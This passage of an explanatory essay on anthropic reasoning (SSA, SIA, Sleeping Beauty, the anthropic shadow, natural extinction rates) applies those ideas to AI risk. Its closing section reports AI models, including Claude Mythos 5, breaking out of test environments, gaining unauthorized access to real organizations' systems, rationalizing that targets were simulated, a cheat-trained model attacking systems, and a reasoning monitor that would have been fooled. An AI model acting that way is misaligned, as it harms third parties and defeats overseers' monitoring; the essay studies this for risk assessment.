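But "doom" no longer means the same thing here. Another commenter distinguishes the end of a simulation from AI destroying an unsimulated Earth, and a third outcome is that intelligence never leaves Earth. An owner who plans to switch off a simulation on a set date will do so no matter how carefully its inhabitants build AI. If an AI destroyed its makers and then expanded beyond Earth, intelligence would still have spread.

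The managers still have a practical reason to focus on the case in which they are not simulated. Their choices could affect an immense future in that case, but could affect hardly anything in a simulation that is about to end. So they can plan as though they were not simulated even if they think that is unlikely, much as a family plans for a house fire.

In that case they can't use simulations to dismiss the late filter, and their probability that almost nobody survives again depends on how sure they are that survivors would be visible. If they give a 10% chance that survivors would be invisible, their probability that almost nobody survives rises from 1% to about 9%. That 9% covers all causes of failure together.

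## Which rule for reasoning from existence is best supported

The adviser's case has now depended twice on which sampling rule we use. Our birth rank gives a Bayes factor of 1,000 for a short future under SSA and of 1 under SIA. The empty sky is also strong evidence for a late filter under SIA, but need not be under SSA. No observation can show which rule is right, so philosophers test the rules on invented cases where the correct answer seems clear.

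### Sleeping Beauty

In the best-known case, Sleeping Beauty goes to bed on Sunday knowing what will happen. Experimenters will toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they will wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they will wake her on Monday, erase her memory of it and wake her again on Tuesday. She can't tell the wakings apart. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

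"Halfers" answer 1/2, because she always knew she would wake at least once. "Thirders" answer 1/3, because two of the three possible wakings follow tails. If each waking counts as an observer, SSA gives 1/2 and SIA gives 1/3.

Thirders appeal to bets. Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, someone offers her a 60-cent ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. If she always buys, then in 1,000 runs she loses about $300 on 500 tickets after heads and gains about $400 on 1,000 tickets after tails, two in each run. A thirder takes this profitable bet. A halfer who bets according to her beliefs turns it down because she values the ticket at 50 cents. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, considers betting one of the conclusive arguments for 1/3.

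A halfer can reply that tails doubles the number of tickets. If the experimenters honored only one ticket per run, the fair price would be 50 cents, even though Beauty would know just as much about the coin. So perhaps she should pay 60 cents for a ticket while still believing that heads and tails are equally likely. Leslie defended the doomsday argument in a similar way, denying that probabilities in such cases must match the bets that would win over endless repetitions. Olum answers that something must be wrong with a method of computing probabilities if it gives odds so far from those at which people should bet.

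Halfers have more trouble when Beauty learns that it is Monday. Like the discovery that you are in Room 1, this news has a Bayes factor of 2 in favor of heads, so a halfer moves from 1/2 to 2/3 for heads. But the experimenters don't need the result until Monday night, so they could toss the coin then. The halfer would be 2/3 sure that a fair coin nobody has tossed yet will land heads. A thirder moves from 1/3 to 1/2, which seems right. "Double halfers" stay at 1/2 throughout, but *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (Thomas 2021) points out that they have to give up the standard rule for updating on evidence.

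Monday here corresponds to an early birth rank in the doomsday argument. Dieks (2007) concludes that thirders should reject the doomsday argument and halfers should accept it, and he thinks the halfers are wrong. Bradley's *Four Problems about Self-Locating Belief* defends both the halfer's answer and the doomsday argument.

### The presumptuous philosopher

In Bostrom's main case against SIA, physicists have narrowed the possibilities to two theories of the universe. The evidence supports both equally, but one implies a universe a trillion times larger, with a trillion times as many observers. The physicists plan an experiment to decide between the theories. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to bother, because the larger universe is already a trillion times as probable. Neal adds that a result favoring the smaller universe would hardly change the philosopher's mind, since the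 chance of a mistake or fraud is much greater than one in a trillion.

Olum accepts that the philosopher is right if the two theories are equally likely before anyone counts observers, but he suggests that they may not be. Suppose a stranger offers to pay you $10 tomorrow for $1 today. If you refuse because you expect to lose money, you must think the chance of being paid is below 10%. You would also refuse if the stranger promised $10 million, so you must then think the chance is below 1 in 10 million. Your confidence in the promise falls as the promised amount grows. If the prior probability of a universe falls in the same way as its size grows, this cancels the advantage a larger universe gets from having more observers, and the theories can be judged on other grounds.

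This penalty must not extend to the length of human history, or the doomsday argument comes back. With a penalty of 1/T on a total of T humans, the calculation becomes:

final weight on total T = prior × 1/T × T × 1/T = prior × 1/T

Olum therefore needs a reason to penalize large universes but not long histories. One possible reason is that the size of the universe is part of a physical theory, while the length of our history depends on wars, diseases and other events whose chances we can estimate separately. That seems reasonable, but it adds an assumption to SIA.

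Neal distinguishes two versions of the case. If the theories give the universe different sizes, he thinks nobody can draw a clear conclusion. If they give it the same size but different densities of observers, he thinks the philosopher's answer is correct. The argument for a late filter is of the second kind, because it holds the number of planets fixed and varies only p, the chance that a planet produces a civilization at our stage. Bostrom's example is therefore a weaker objection to that argument than it first appears.

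But even the second version has strange results. Brewer and colleagues imagine Alice, who has spent her whole life in a jail cell and has never seen a star. She spreads her credence evenly over the powers of ten for the chance that life arises on a suitable planet. If she then weights each value by the number of observers it implies, she becomes 99.9% sure that the chance is above 1 in 1,000, so she can conclude that the galaxy is full of life.

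Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*, replies to Olum that SIA is an ad hoc hypothesis with no compelling argument behind it, and describes a case where he thinks it would have failed. In a universe whose expansion accelerates, we can never reach some regions. If only observers within reach count, SIA favors a universe without this limit, because it would have more of them. Since 1998, astronomers have had good evidence that our universe has this limit. This counts against SIA only if observers beyond the limit should not be counted, and Ćirković calls their status unclear.

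Rejecting SIA doesn't get rid of presumptuousness. *The Noonday Argument* (Lacki 2021) shows that SSA produces extreme confidence in the opposite direction. Suppose you give a one-in-a-billion chance to solipsism, the idea that you are the only conscious being and everyone else is an illusion. If 100 billion people have really lived, the chance that a random one of them is you is 1 in 100 billion, compared with 1 if solipsism is true. The resulting Bayes factor of 100 billion makes you 99% sure that nobody else exists. Lacki avoids this conclusion by considering the other lives a solitary mind might have imagined. If it could equally well have imagined any of 100 billion lives, the chance that it imagined yours is also 1 in 100 billion, and the Bayes factor falls to 1.

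### Ordinary sampling, and Adam and Eve

SSA has the advantage of treating people like any other sample. Brewer and colleagues suppose that Alice knows she was born in Wales but has no idea how many people live there or in the United States. If she starts by treating every possible Welsh share of the two countries' combined population as equally likely, her birthplace raises her probability that Wales has more people from 1/2 to 3/4. She is wrong, but the same reasoning leads the many more people born in the United States to the right answer.

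Something like SSA also seems necessary for science in a very large universe. Somewhere in such a universe, faulty instruments will have produced every possible misleading result, so the fact that somebody obtained a result proves nothing. Bostrom argues that we can trust our own results if we reason as if we were random observers, because most observers are not misled. But Neal notes that people who accept both SSA and SIA can make the same argument. The success of ordinary sampling supports reasoning as if we were random observers, though it is no reason to reject SIA.

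Olum finds that using SSA without SIA produces an odd jump in probability. Suppose a coin toss leads to ten billion people if it lands tails and a smaller, known number if it lands heads. As that smaller number shrinks toward zero, your probability of heads under SIA falls smoothly toward zero. Under SSA alone, it stays at 1/2 even when heads would lead to only one person, then drops to zero when heads would lead to nobody.

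*The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (Bostrom, 2001) describes stranger consequences of SSA. Adam and Eve know that they are the first two humans. If Eve becomes pregnant, their descendants will bring the total number of humans to two billion; otherwise it will remain two. Under SSA, their early birth ranks are a billion times as probable if she does not conceive, so they can do without contraception. In a variation, Adam firmly decides that they will have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave, and by the same reasoning he can expect the deer to appear.

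Ćirković discusses a version with a world government in the year 2100. Astronomers say there is a 90% chance that a burst of gamma rays will damage human settlements, and the government resolves to found many new colonies if the burst happens. If the colonies would multiply the total number of humans by 1,000, SSA changes the odds of a burst from 9:1 to 9:1,000, or less than 1%. In Olum's similar case, the danger is a supernova. The star may already have exploded, so a decision made today would change what people should believe about the past.

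Ćirković thinks defenders of SSA can accept this, because a real paradox would require a later event that could prevent its own cause, as when a time traveler kills an ancestor. New colonies can't prevent the burst that led people to build them. Olum also appeals to the intuition that the chance of an event, such as an asteroid strike, should not depend on its consequences. Ćirković answers that the chance of an asteroid strike only expresses our ignorance, and that intuition is a poor guide to the order of causes in time.

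These replies show that SSA is consistent, but not that the government should stop building shelters. If thousands of planets had similar governments, bursts would strike about 90% of them, whatever they had resolved. SSA would then correctly give each government a risk of about 90%, because the other planets' colonists would really exist. SSA gives the reassuring answer only for a government that is alone in the universe. It is hard to see why the existence of distant planets should affect whether a burst is on its way.

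Bostrom found some of these results harder to accept than the doomsday argument, so he replaced SSA with a modified version that avoids both (Bostrom 2000). The modified version lets people exclude some observers from their reference class, so Adam, for example, need not count his possible descendants. Thomas notes that this flexibility lets Bostrom escape the doomsday argument. It also means that SSA gives no definite answer until someone has chosen a reference class.

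### Whether the reference class matters

Olum uses a case much like Bostrom's rock in Room 2 to show how awkward that choice can be. Suppose a coin toss leads to ten humans if it lands heads, and to the same ten humans plus 990 chimpanzees if it lands tails, and you are one of the humans. Under SSA, you should be 99% sure of heads if chimpanzees belong to the reference class, but only 50% sure if they don't.

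Bostrom compares choosing a class to choosing a prior. Neal objects that a prior expresses beliefs about the world, whereas a reference class at most expresses an ethical judgment, which should not affect anyone's view of the facts. He also shows that the problem disappears if SSA and SIA are combined. Let C be the number of observers in the class, and D the number who have exactly your evidence:

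weight under SSA alone = prior × D ÷ C

weight under SSA and SIA together = prior × C × D ÷ C = prior × D

The size of the class drops out, as long as the class contains everyone who might have your evidence.

Neal prefers to use neither assumption. In his method, full non-indexical conditioning (the FNC that Grace applied to the filter), your evidence is that somebody has exactly your memories. He imagines an experiment with between one and 20 subjects, who each toss a coin three times. You get heads, tails, tails. If your evidence is only that somebody got this sequence, 20 subjects become about seven times as probable as one. But being recruited should make 20 subjects 20 times as probable as one. Conditioning on your complete memories gives the factor of 20, because they are so unlikely to belong to any particular subject that the chance of somebody having them rises in direct proportion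 to the number of subjects.

The method works this way only if you are unlikely to have exact duplicates, and Neal restricts it to universes small enough to make them unlikely. In a much larger universe, someone with your memories would almost certainly exist whatever the value of p, so your existence would no longer favor a high p.

Full indexical conditioning, the rule that Brewer and colleagues propose, adds the random draw. If there are M observers, and each has a tiny chance ε of being exactly like you, the result is:

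chance that you exist × chance that a random draw picks you = (ε × M) × 1/M = ε

M cancels, so Alice can no longer infer from her cell that the galaxy is full of life. She learns only that the universe contains at least one observer. In the doomsday argument, being exactly like you includes having your birth rank, which only one person can have. The first factor therefore stops growing with the total number of people, T, while the second still shrinks, which leaves the familiar 1/T.

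They also claim that the choice of reference class does not affect substantive conclusions, provided that the class is large enough for the question. Someone born in Wales has evidence that the Welsh are a large share of the British, and that the British are a large share of humanity. Making the class larger just adds another share to the product. For the total number of humans, T, this gives:

weight on total T = prior × (human share of the class) × 1/T

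If the human share is the same for every T, it makes no difference. If it varies with T, the answer changes. The managers' example compares totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion humans, with a 1% prior on the smaller:

| Who else is in the class | Bayes factor for the smaller total | Final probability of the smaller total |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,000 | 91% |
| 99 others for every human | 1,000 | 91% |
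| 200 trillion others, however many humans there are | 2 | 2% |

All three classes include every human, so all are large enough, but the answers range from 2% to 91%. The last row is often the most realistic. The number of Neanderthals, or of aliens in distant galaxies, doesn't depend on how long humanity lasts. The more such observers the class contains, the closer the Bayes factor gets to 1.

The claim therefore holds for the form of the calculation but not for the conclusion that matters here. Brewer and colleagues recognize that the extra share matters to someone who wants to know the number of *Homo sapiens*, and they leave a formal theory of reference classes to later work. Until such a theory exists, their support for the doomsday argument depends on the choice of reference class, as SSA's does.

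### Starting from known chances

Thomas starts from the principle that if you know the chance of an event, you should normally be exactly that confident of it. Thomas considers a situation normal if you know who you are and what time it is. Beauty lacks this knowledge when she wakes, but her answer follows from what she would believe if she had it. If she learned that it was Monday, she should assign 1/2 each to heads and tails. If she learned instead that it was either Monday after heads or Tuesday after tails, she should again assign 1/2 to each. All three possible wakings must therefore be equally likely, so the probability of heads is 1/3.

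The principle blocks the doomsday argument. Thomas supposes we know there is a 50% chance that there will be 100 billion humans in total and a 50% chance that there will be 100 quadrillion. Someone who knows they are the 70 billionth human is in the normal situation, so they should give each total a probability of 50%. A person with no idea who they were would therefore have to be almost certain of the larger total. Thomas is not troubled by this, because nobody has ever been so ignorant. The same principle leaves the risk from gamma rays at 90% whatever the government decides. In the later paper on the anthropic shadow, Thomas argues that everyday reasoning about coin tosses should not depend on how the result might affect the size of the population.

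The principle helps less when nobody knows the chances. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines a device that will either kill everyone or secure humanity's future for millions of years, depending on whether an unmeasured digit of a physical constant is even or odd. The digit is already fixed, so it has no chance of being otherwise. If we start with even odds and then update on our early birth rank, we seem forced to conclude that we are doomed. On Thomas's approach, the even odds already reflect our knowledge of where we are in history, so there is nothing left to update on. This fairly describes how people usually form such judgments.

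Thomas's principle allows the argument for a late filter. Suppose a coin toss had fixed p at either 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻³⁰. Someone with exactly our evidence would be far more likely to exist if p were 10⁻⁵, so the existence of such a person would favor that value. In a universe large enough to contain duplicates of us, Thomas accepts that we should favor worlds with more of them, as the presumptuous philosopher does, and calls this the least satisfying part of the theory.

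### Keeping two kinds of fact apart

Lacki blames the trouble on mixing facts about the world with facts about one's own place in it, and compares three versions of Beauty's experiment:

- The experimenters carry out both the short and the long version on her, one after the other. She knows everything about the world except which day it is, and only one of her three wakings belongs to the short version, so its probability is 1/3.
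- They choose one of the two versions by a fixed method that she knows nothing about. She has no reason to favor either, so the probability of the short version is 1/2. It stays there when she learns that it is Monday, because somebody wakes on Monday in both versions.
- They choose as before, but in the long version they wake her on only one of the two days. Being awake on Monday is now an event that might not have happened, and learning of it raises the probability of the short version to 2/3.

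Lacki thinks the doomsday argument treats the second kind of case as if it were the third. Somebody is the 109 billionth human whether our history is short or long, so that fact favors neither.

The method still allows ordinary sampling. Suppose an urn contains either one ball or ten, and 100 astronomers at a conference each draw a ball and put it back. You draw ball number 1. Lacki lists every way the draws could have gone, recording which astronomer drew which ball. If the urn has ten balls, you draw ball 1 in only a tenth of these outcomes, so your draw gives a Bayes factor of 10 in favor of the one-ball urn. This calculation doesn't assume that you are typical.

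Lacki acknowledges a drawback of this separation. If the universe is infinite and radioactive decay decides between the versions, both happen somewhere to someone just like Beauty, and the probability of the short version becomes 1/3 instead of 1/2. Her answer then depends on whether the universe is infinite, which is the same kind of dependence on distant places that Olum criticized in SSA.

### Choosing a policy

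Armstrong's anthropic decision theory gives up looking for the right probability and asks what Beauty should do. Her Monday and Tuesday selves are in identical situations and will make the same choice, so she is really choosing a policy for both. Suppose a ticket costs x dollars and pays $1 if the coin landed tails. If she wants the largest total winnings, the policy of buying is worth:

½ × (−x) + ½ × 2 × (1 − x)

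This is positive when x is below 2/3, so she bets like a thirder. If she cares about the average winnings per waking, the factor of 2 drops out and she should pay at most 50 cents, like a halfer. Her information is the same in both cases, and only her aims differ.

The theory explains why the betting argument failed to settle the dispute between halfers and thirders. Applied to the doomsday argument, it implies that someone who cares about the total gains of everyone affected should ignore birth rank. Someone who cares about the average gain per person should act as if the doomsday argument were sound, because a gain for one person raises the average much more in a small population. The theory does not provide an estimate of how likely humanity is to survive.

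### What each rule implies

In the table, "stated" marks a verdict given by the rule's supporters or by whoever made the argument, and "derived" marks one that follows from applying the rule to the managers' example.

| Rule | Doomsday argument from birth rank | Support for a late filter from our existence and the empty sky |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | Succeeds if the class is all humans (stated) | Depends on the reference class (stated) |
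| SIA | Fails (stated) | Strong (stated) |
| Full non-indexical conditioning | Fails (stated) | Mild pessimism about our prospects (stated), with no boost to p in a universe full of duplicates (derived) |
| Full indexical conditioning | Succeeds (stated), but weakens as the class takes in others whose number is fixed (derived) | A boost to p of up to 10⁸, falling to 1 in a very large universe (derived) |
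| Fine-graining | Fails (stated) | No boost to p in an infinite universe (derived) |
| Known chances first | Fails (stated) | A boost to p, as under SIA (derived) |
| Anthropic decision theory | Depends on one's aims (derived) | Depends on one's aims (derived) |

No argument settles the choice of rule. Every rule that gives probabilities has at least one consequence that its own supporters find uncomfortable, and supporters of different rules disagree about which consequence is worst. But the case against the doomsday argument is better than the case for it. Four of the rules reject it for different reasons, and anyone who accepts it must also accept that plans for space colonies change the odds of a gamma-ray burst. Even then, its factor of 1,000 holds only if the reference class has few members besides humans.

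The argument for a late filter is better supported, because SIA is not the only rule that favors a high p. The size of the boost is much less certain, because under three of the rules the boost disappears if the universe is large enough, and astronomers cannot see how far it extends beyond the part we observe.

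## What survival and near misses show

The managers could answer the adviser's arguments from births, planets and stars by pointing out that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years and that the first years of powerful AI have passed without a catastrophe. The adviser can reply that the anthropic shadow makes any such record worthless as evidence, because everyone who looks back finds that their ancestors survived, however dangerous the past was.

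### Where the factor of 5.5 comes from

Ćirković and colleagues illustrate the anthropic shadow with supervolcanoes. The eruption of Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago may have reduced humanity to around 1,000 people. In their example, an eruption on this scale has a 0.5 chance of happening in a given million years, and humans have a 0.1 chance of surviving one.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 planets like ours, 500 have no eruption over a million years, and all 500 still have observers at the end. The other 500 have an eruption, and observers survive on only 50 of them. Of the 550 planets with observers, 50, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. Survivors judging by their own history would therefore estimate the chance of an eruption at 1 in 11, when it was actually 1 in 2. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the real danger is 5.5 times the survivors' estimate.

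The same steps work for other numbers. Let c be the chance of an eruption and d the chance that an eruption is deadly:

share of surviving planets with a past eruption = c × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − c × d)

true chance ÷ this share = (1 − c × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With c at 0.5 and d at 0.9, the second line gives 5.5. As d approaches 1, the result grows without limit, because no surviving planet has ever had an eruption that was certain to kill everyone. For such events, Ćirković and colleagues say we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates." Ćirković's *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), which introduced the calculation, notes that we can expect a large catastrophe tomorrow even though we cannot expect to find traces of one from yesterday.

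The supposed bias affects only estimates based mainly on evidence from Earth, such as the frequency of asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and nearby exploding stars. It hardly affects estimates of the risk of colliding with a black hole, because astronomers base those on what they know about our part of the galaxy.

Ćirković and colleagues also used the anthropic shadow to challenge a well-known argument that particle accelerators are safe. Cosmic rays have struck the Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years with far more energy than any accelerator can produce, and both are still here. They reply that nobody could have observed anything else, so this survival should be no comfort.

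### Two effects that cancel

Thomas accepts that survivors who already know the true chance of an eruption is 1 in 2 should expect to find eruptions in only 1 period in 11, but thinks this calculation answers the wrong question. A geologist knows what the rocks contain and wants to work out the chance from that.

Suppose, as before, that nine eruptions in ten are deadly, and that the rocks cover 11 periods and contain traces of one eruption. The table compares three possible values for the chance of an eruption in each period.

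| | 1 in 2 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that observers survive all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 91% |
| Chance of exactly one eruption, if they survive | 39% | 9.9% | 1.1% |
| Chance of both | 0.05% | 3.9% | 1.0% |

Survival is most probable if eruptions are rare, so the first row favors the lowest value. The second row favors the highest value, because survivors tend to have had fewer eruptions than the true chance would suggest. Our evidence includes both facts, so we multiply the rows. The best of the three values is then 1 in 11, exactly the frequency of eruptions in the record. Thomas shows that the two effects always cancel, and that with a long enough record the geologist should become confident that the true chance is close to the observed frequency.

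Each entry in the last row can be found more quickly by multiplying the ordinary chance of getting one eruption in 11 periods by the 1 in 10 chance that this eruption was not deadly. The 1 in 10 is the same for every entry, so it does not change their relative sizes. Thomas compares this to a man who tosses a coin many times while his dog, which barks at most heads, happens to stay silent. Once he has counted the heads, he learns nothing more about the coin from the silence.

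The factor of 5.5 comes from looking only at the second row. Thomas calls this a form of base-rate neglect, the mistake a doctor would make by diagnosing Marfan syndrome from an eye problem and forgetting how rare the syndrome is.

The result holds even if every eruption is deadly. A record with no eruptions is then like a coin that has landed tails 1,000 times in a row. The chance of heads is probably a little above zero, but we should think it is small. By the same reasoning, the survival of the Earth and the Moon is good evidence that cosmic rays don't destroy planets.

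### The Earthling and the Martian

A defender of the anthropic shadow may object that this treats our own survival too much like an ordinary observation. Thomas answers by imagining two observers. Jack is the latest in a long line of Earthlings. Jill, his contemporary, lives on Mars, where nobody is at risk of extinction, and has studied Earth's geology.

If an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, Jill would still exist and could have found out about it. No selection effect limits what she can observe, so she should estimate the chance of an eruption directly from the observed frequency. Suppose that Jack and Jill share everything they know, including that they both exist. They then differ only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Given the shared facts, each of them could be either of two people, whatever the chance of an eruption. Learning which one they are therefore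 has a Bayes factor of 1, so Jack should agree with Jill about that chance.

This reasoning relies on Thomas's view that people should normally match their confidence to known chances, but supporters of SSA and SIA can reach the same answer in other ways. Suppose the Cold War had either a 99% or a 10% chance of ending in human extinction, and we began with even odds between the two. The chance of surviving was 1% in the first case and 90% in the second, so our survival favors the lower risk by a factor of 90. SSA and SIA give different starting odds because histories that end in extinction contain fewer people, but both give final odds of 90:1 if all the surviving histories have the same population. If some of those histories are much longer than others, the doomsday argument also applies under SSA, but that is a separate dispute.

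Denying that survival is evidence also leads to bad decisions. Suppose a forager has two baskets of mushrooms. In one, 999 mushrooms in 1,000 are deadly, and in the other, only 1 in 1,000 is. She doesn't know which is which. She eats a mushroom from one basket, survives, and has to eat another. If her survival were not evidence, she would have no reason to prefer either basket. But her chance of surviving both meals is about 50% if she sticks with the same basket and about 1 in 1,000 if she switches.

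Her best plan would be the same if a poisonous mushroom left her awake but permanently unable to act, instead of killing her, provided she considered this exactly as bad as dying. Someone who can't act has no decisions to make. She could observe this outcome, however, so there would be no anthropic shadow. Since removing the shadow changes none of her decisions, the shadow can't have been a reason for extra caution.

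### The best defense of the shadow

The shadow does return if we make two more assumptions. The first is that there are so many inhabited planets that observers survive somewhere however common eruptions are. The second is that we should reason as if we were drawn at random from only those observers who have reached the same point in their planet's history as us. Everyone in that group has survived by definition, so survival is no longer evidence. The first row of the table drops out, and the second row favors frequent eruptions. The argument resembles a respectable explanation of why Earth is so well suited to life, which is that some of so many planets were bound to be suited to life, and observers could only live on those.

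"The same point" is hard to define on another planet. It could mean 4.5 billion years after the planet formed, or 100,000 years after its inhabitants began to speak. If the reference class also includes people who lived earlier, survival becomes evidence again, because a larger share of people live late on planets with few eruptions. But the doomsday argument then applies too. The anthropic shadow therefore needs a very narrow reference class, too narrow for the doomsday argument to work.

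The defense also depends on the danger being the same on every planet. Suppose instead that half of all planets have a 1 in 2 chance of an eruption in each period, and the other half a 1 in 100 chance. After 11 periods, 0.14% of the violent planets still have observers, compared with 91% of the calm ones. A random survivor is about 650 times as likely to be on a calm planet as on a violent one, so survival is good evidence that one's planet is calm. The shadow remains only for dangers that are equally common everywhere and whose frequency we don't know.

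Vacuum collapse might be such a danger. Physicists have speculated that empty space could suddenly change into a different state, destroying every planet nearby and preventing new ones from forming. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) looked for a limit on how often this could happen that the shadow could not distort. If collapses were frequent, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, before the destruction began. But Earth formed rather late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. From this they inferred with 95% confidence that the average wait for a collapse is at least 2.5 billion years.

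Thomas thinks we can use the simpler fact that nothing of the kind has happened here in 13.7 billion years. At the same level of confidence, this means the average wait is at least 4.5 billion years. So allowing for the shadow changes the limit by less than a factor of two, even for a danger to which the defense applies well.

### The natural risk of extinction

If survival is evidence, we can use it to put a limit on how dangerous nature has been. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, assume that natural causes give humanity the same risk of extinction every year. If the yearly rate is μ, then:

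chance of surviving t years = e^(−μ × t)

If the yearly risk of extinction had been high, our ancestors would have been very unlikely to survive as long as they did. The table shows the yearly risks that would have given them a 1 in 10 chance and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of surviving that long.

| Record of survival | Length in years | Risk leaving a 1 in 10 chance | Risk leaving a one in a million chance |
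|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, from fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, from older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the risk of human extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. These limits cover every natural danger our ancestors faced, including any that scientists have not discovered.

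They then checked whether a selection effect could have misled them. Our species had to develop something, perhaps language or science, before anyone could study its history. If that took a long time, only people with a long history could do the calculation. The effect turned out to be small if the development happened by chance. Suppose that extinction usually came within 1,000 years and that science usually took a million. The few human species lucky enough to develop science would have done so unusually fast, and would look back on a history of only about 1,000 years. Our history is far longer. In their simplest model, the correction loosens the limit of 1 in 14,000 by a factor of 1.2 at most.

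The correction is large only if science always takes about 200,000 years to develop. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible. In parts of Africa, people made art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before such behavior became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

Thomas argues that no correction is needed even then. The adjusted formula treats it as given that humans survived long enough to become observers, and counts only the time since then as evidence. But a species that needs 200,000 years to develop science is much more likely to do so if the risk of extinction is low, so those years are evidence too, as they would be for an outside observer who had watched the whole process. Including them restores the original limits.

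Other evidence fits these limits. Species closely related to ours typically lasted more than half a million years, and mass extinctions have happened only about once every 30 million years. Selection effects are less of a concern with this evidence because the fate of species that died out long ago has little to do with our ability to study them.

The limits don't apply to new dangers, or to old ones that people have made worse. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and one in two. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that if only 1 nuclear war in 1,000 caused human extinction, the risk of extinction in 1962 was more than four times their most cautious limit. They conclude that the greater risks probably come from human activity, and mention artificial general intelligence as a possible future example.

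### A few quiet years with AI

We can apply the same method to AI, but the record is very short. If we count five years of powerful AI without a catastrophe, they rule out only risks above 37% a year, by the same standard that gave a limit of 1 in 87,000 from 200,000 years.

Five quiet years hardly distinguish between the levels of risk that people argue about. If the risk is 1 in 100 a year, the chance of five quiet years is 95.1%, and if it is 1 in 1,000, the chance is 99.5%. The Bayes factor in favor of the lower risk is 1.05. A defender of the anthropic shadow could say that the danger from AI might be equally common on every planet, so our survival should count for nothing. That would lower the factor from 1.05 to 1, which makes no practical difference.

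Even this overstates how much we can learn from the years without a catastrophe, because the formula assumes that the risk stayed the same, while laboratories have released much more capable systems each year. The absence of a catastrophe from weaker systems is evidence about those systems, and applying it to stronger ones requires a further reason to think that the danger doesn't grow with ability. The same limit would apply to Jill if she were watching safely from Mars, where there would be no selection effect.

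The managers have the same problem with their own record. Their staff put the risk of catastrophe from the next training run at 1 in 1,000. To rule out a higher risk by the same standard, using past runs alone, the laboratory would need about 2,300 runs without a catastrophe, each as dangerous as the planned run.

### What near misses add

Managers can learn much more from a near miss than from a quiet year. The people involved survive, so they can investigate why it happened and what kept it from becoming worse.

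In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. The company Anthropic then searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. It reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. Its fuller account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), added a fourth case that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others of similar severity.

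All four incidents happened in exercises, built by the same outside partner, in which a model attacks a practice target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The company had also switched off its usual cybersecurity safeguards for the tests, which is standard practice. None of the incidents came close to threatening humanity. They are near misses in a looser sense, because models did serious things nobody had authorized and similar behavior in a stronger system could do far more harm.

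Counting such incidents is a poor way to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, because the details of the incidents are far more informative than their number. In a more general version of their model, Ćirković and colleagues treat the deadliness of a disaster as unknown and begin with every value equally likely. The average chance that a disaster is deadly then starts at 1 in 2, and surviving four of them lowers it to 1 in 6. That is implausibly high as the chance that the next incident will kill everyone, given what happened in the first four. In each case a single model pursued the exercise it had been given, and the company Anthropic found no sign that any of the models coordinated with others or tried to hide what they had done.

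The investigation also changed the company's view of the cause. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly stated that the systems they were attacking were part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models themselves were at fault, both for interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue, which the company calls biased reasoning, and for being reckless about the harm they might do.

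Investigators reran the models from points partway through the incidents. When they gave Claude Mythos 5 clearer evidence that the systems were real, it stopped only if that evidence was unambiguous. An unreleased research model had originally stopped its attack on its own when it realized that its target was real, but it kept going in most of the reruns, so the original outcome may have been luck.

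Investigators can come close to rerunning an incident that involved an AI model, and so learn about outcomes that never happened, which is the information the anthropic shadow is supposed to hide. Geologists can't rerun the Toba eruption to find out how often our ancestors would have survived it.

A separate test helps rule out the configuration mistake as the full explanation. In that test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The company reports in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that the model exceeded the exercise's intended limits in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations.

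Flaws in training may also be part of the cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks it could cheat on. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, but several of the company's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training explains everything and warns that future incidents may have different causes.

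The incidents also exposed weaknesses in the safeguards. The company had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment, and its checks before release had given no warning of misbehavior this serious. When it later tested its monitoring systems on records of the incidents, new monitors that can block an action as it happens caught the behavior reliably. Another kind, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterward, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the model's statement that its surroundings were simulated as true.

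That failure matters for anyone who calculates risk by multiplying probabilities. Suppose the managers' staff had reached 1 in 1,000 by assuming that a catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail, each with a 1 in 10 chance of failing. That estimate is correct only if the safeguards fail independently. In the Mythos 5 incident, the same biased reasoning that led the model to continue would also have misled the monitor. If the first safeguard's failure gives each of the others a 1 in 2 chance of failing, the risk becomes 1/10 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1 in 40. That is 25 times the original estimate and well above the managers' limit of 1 in 100.

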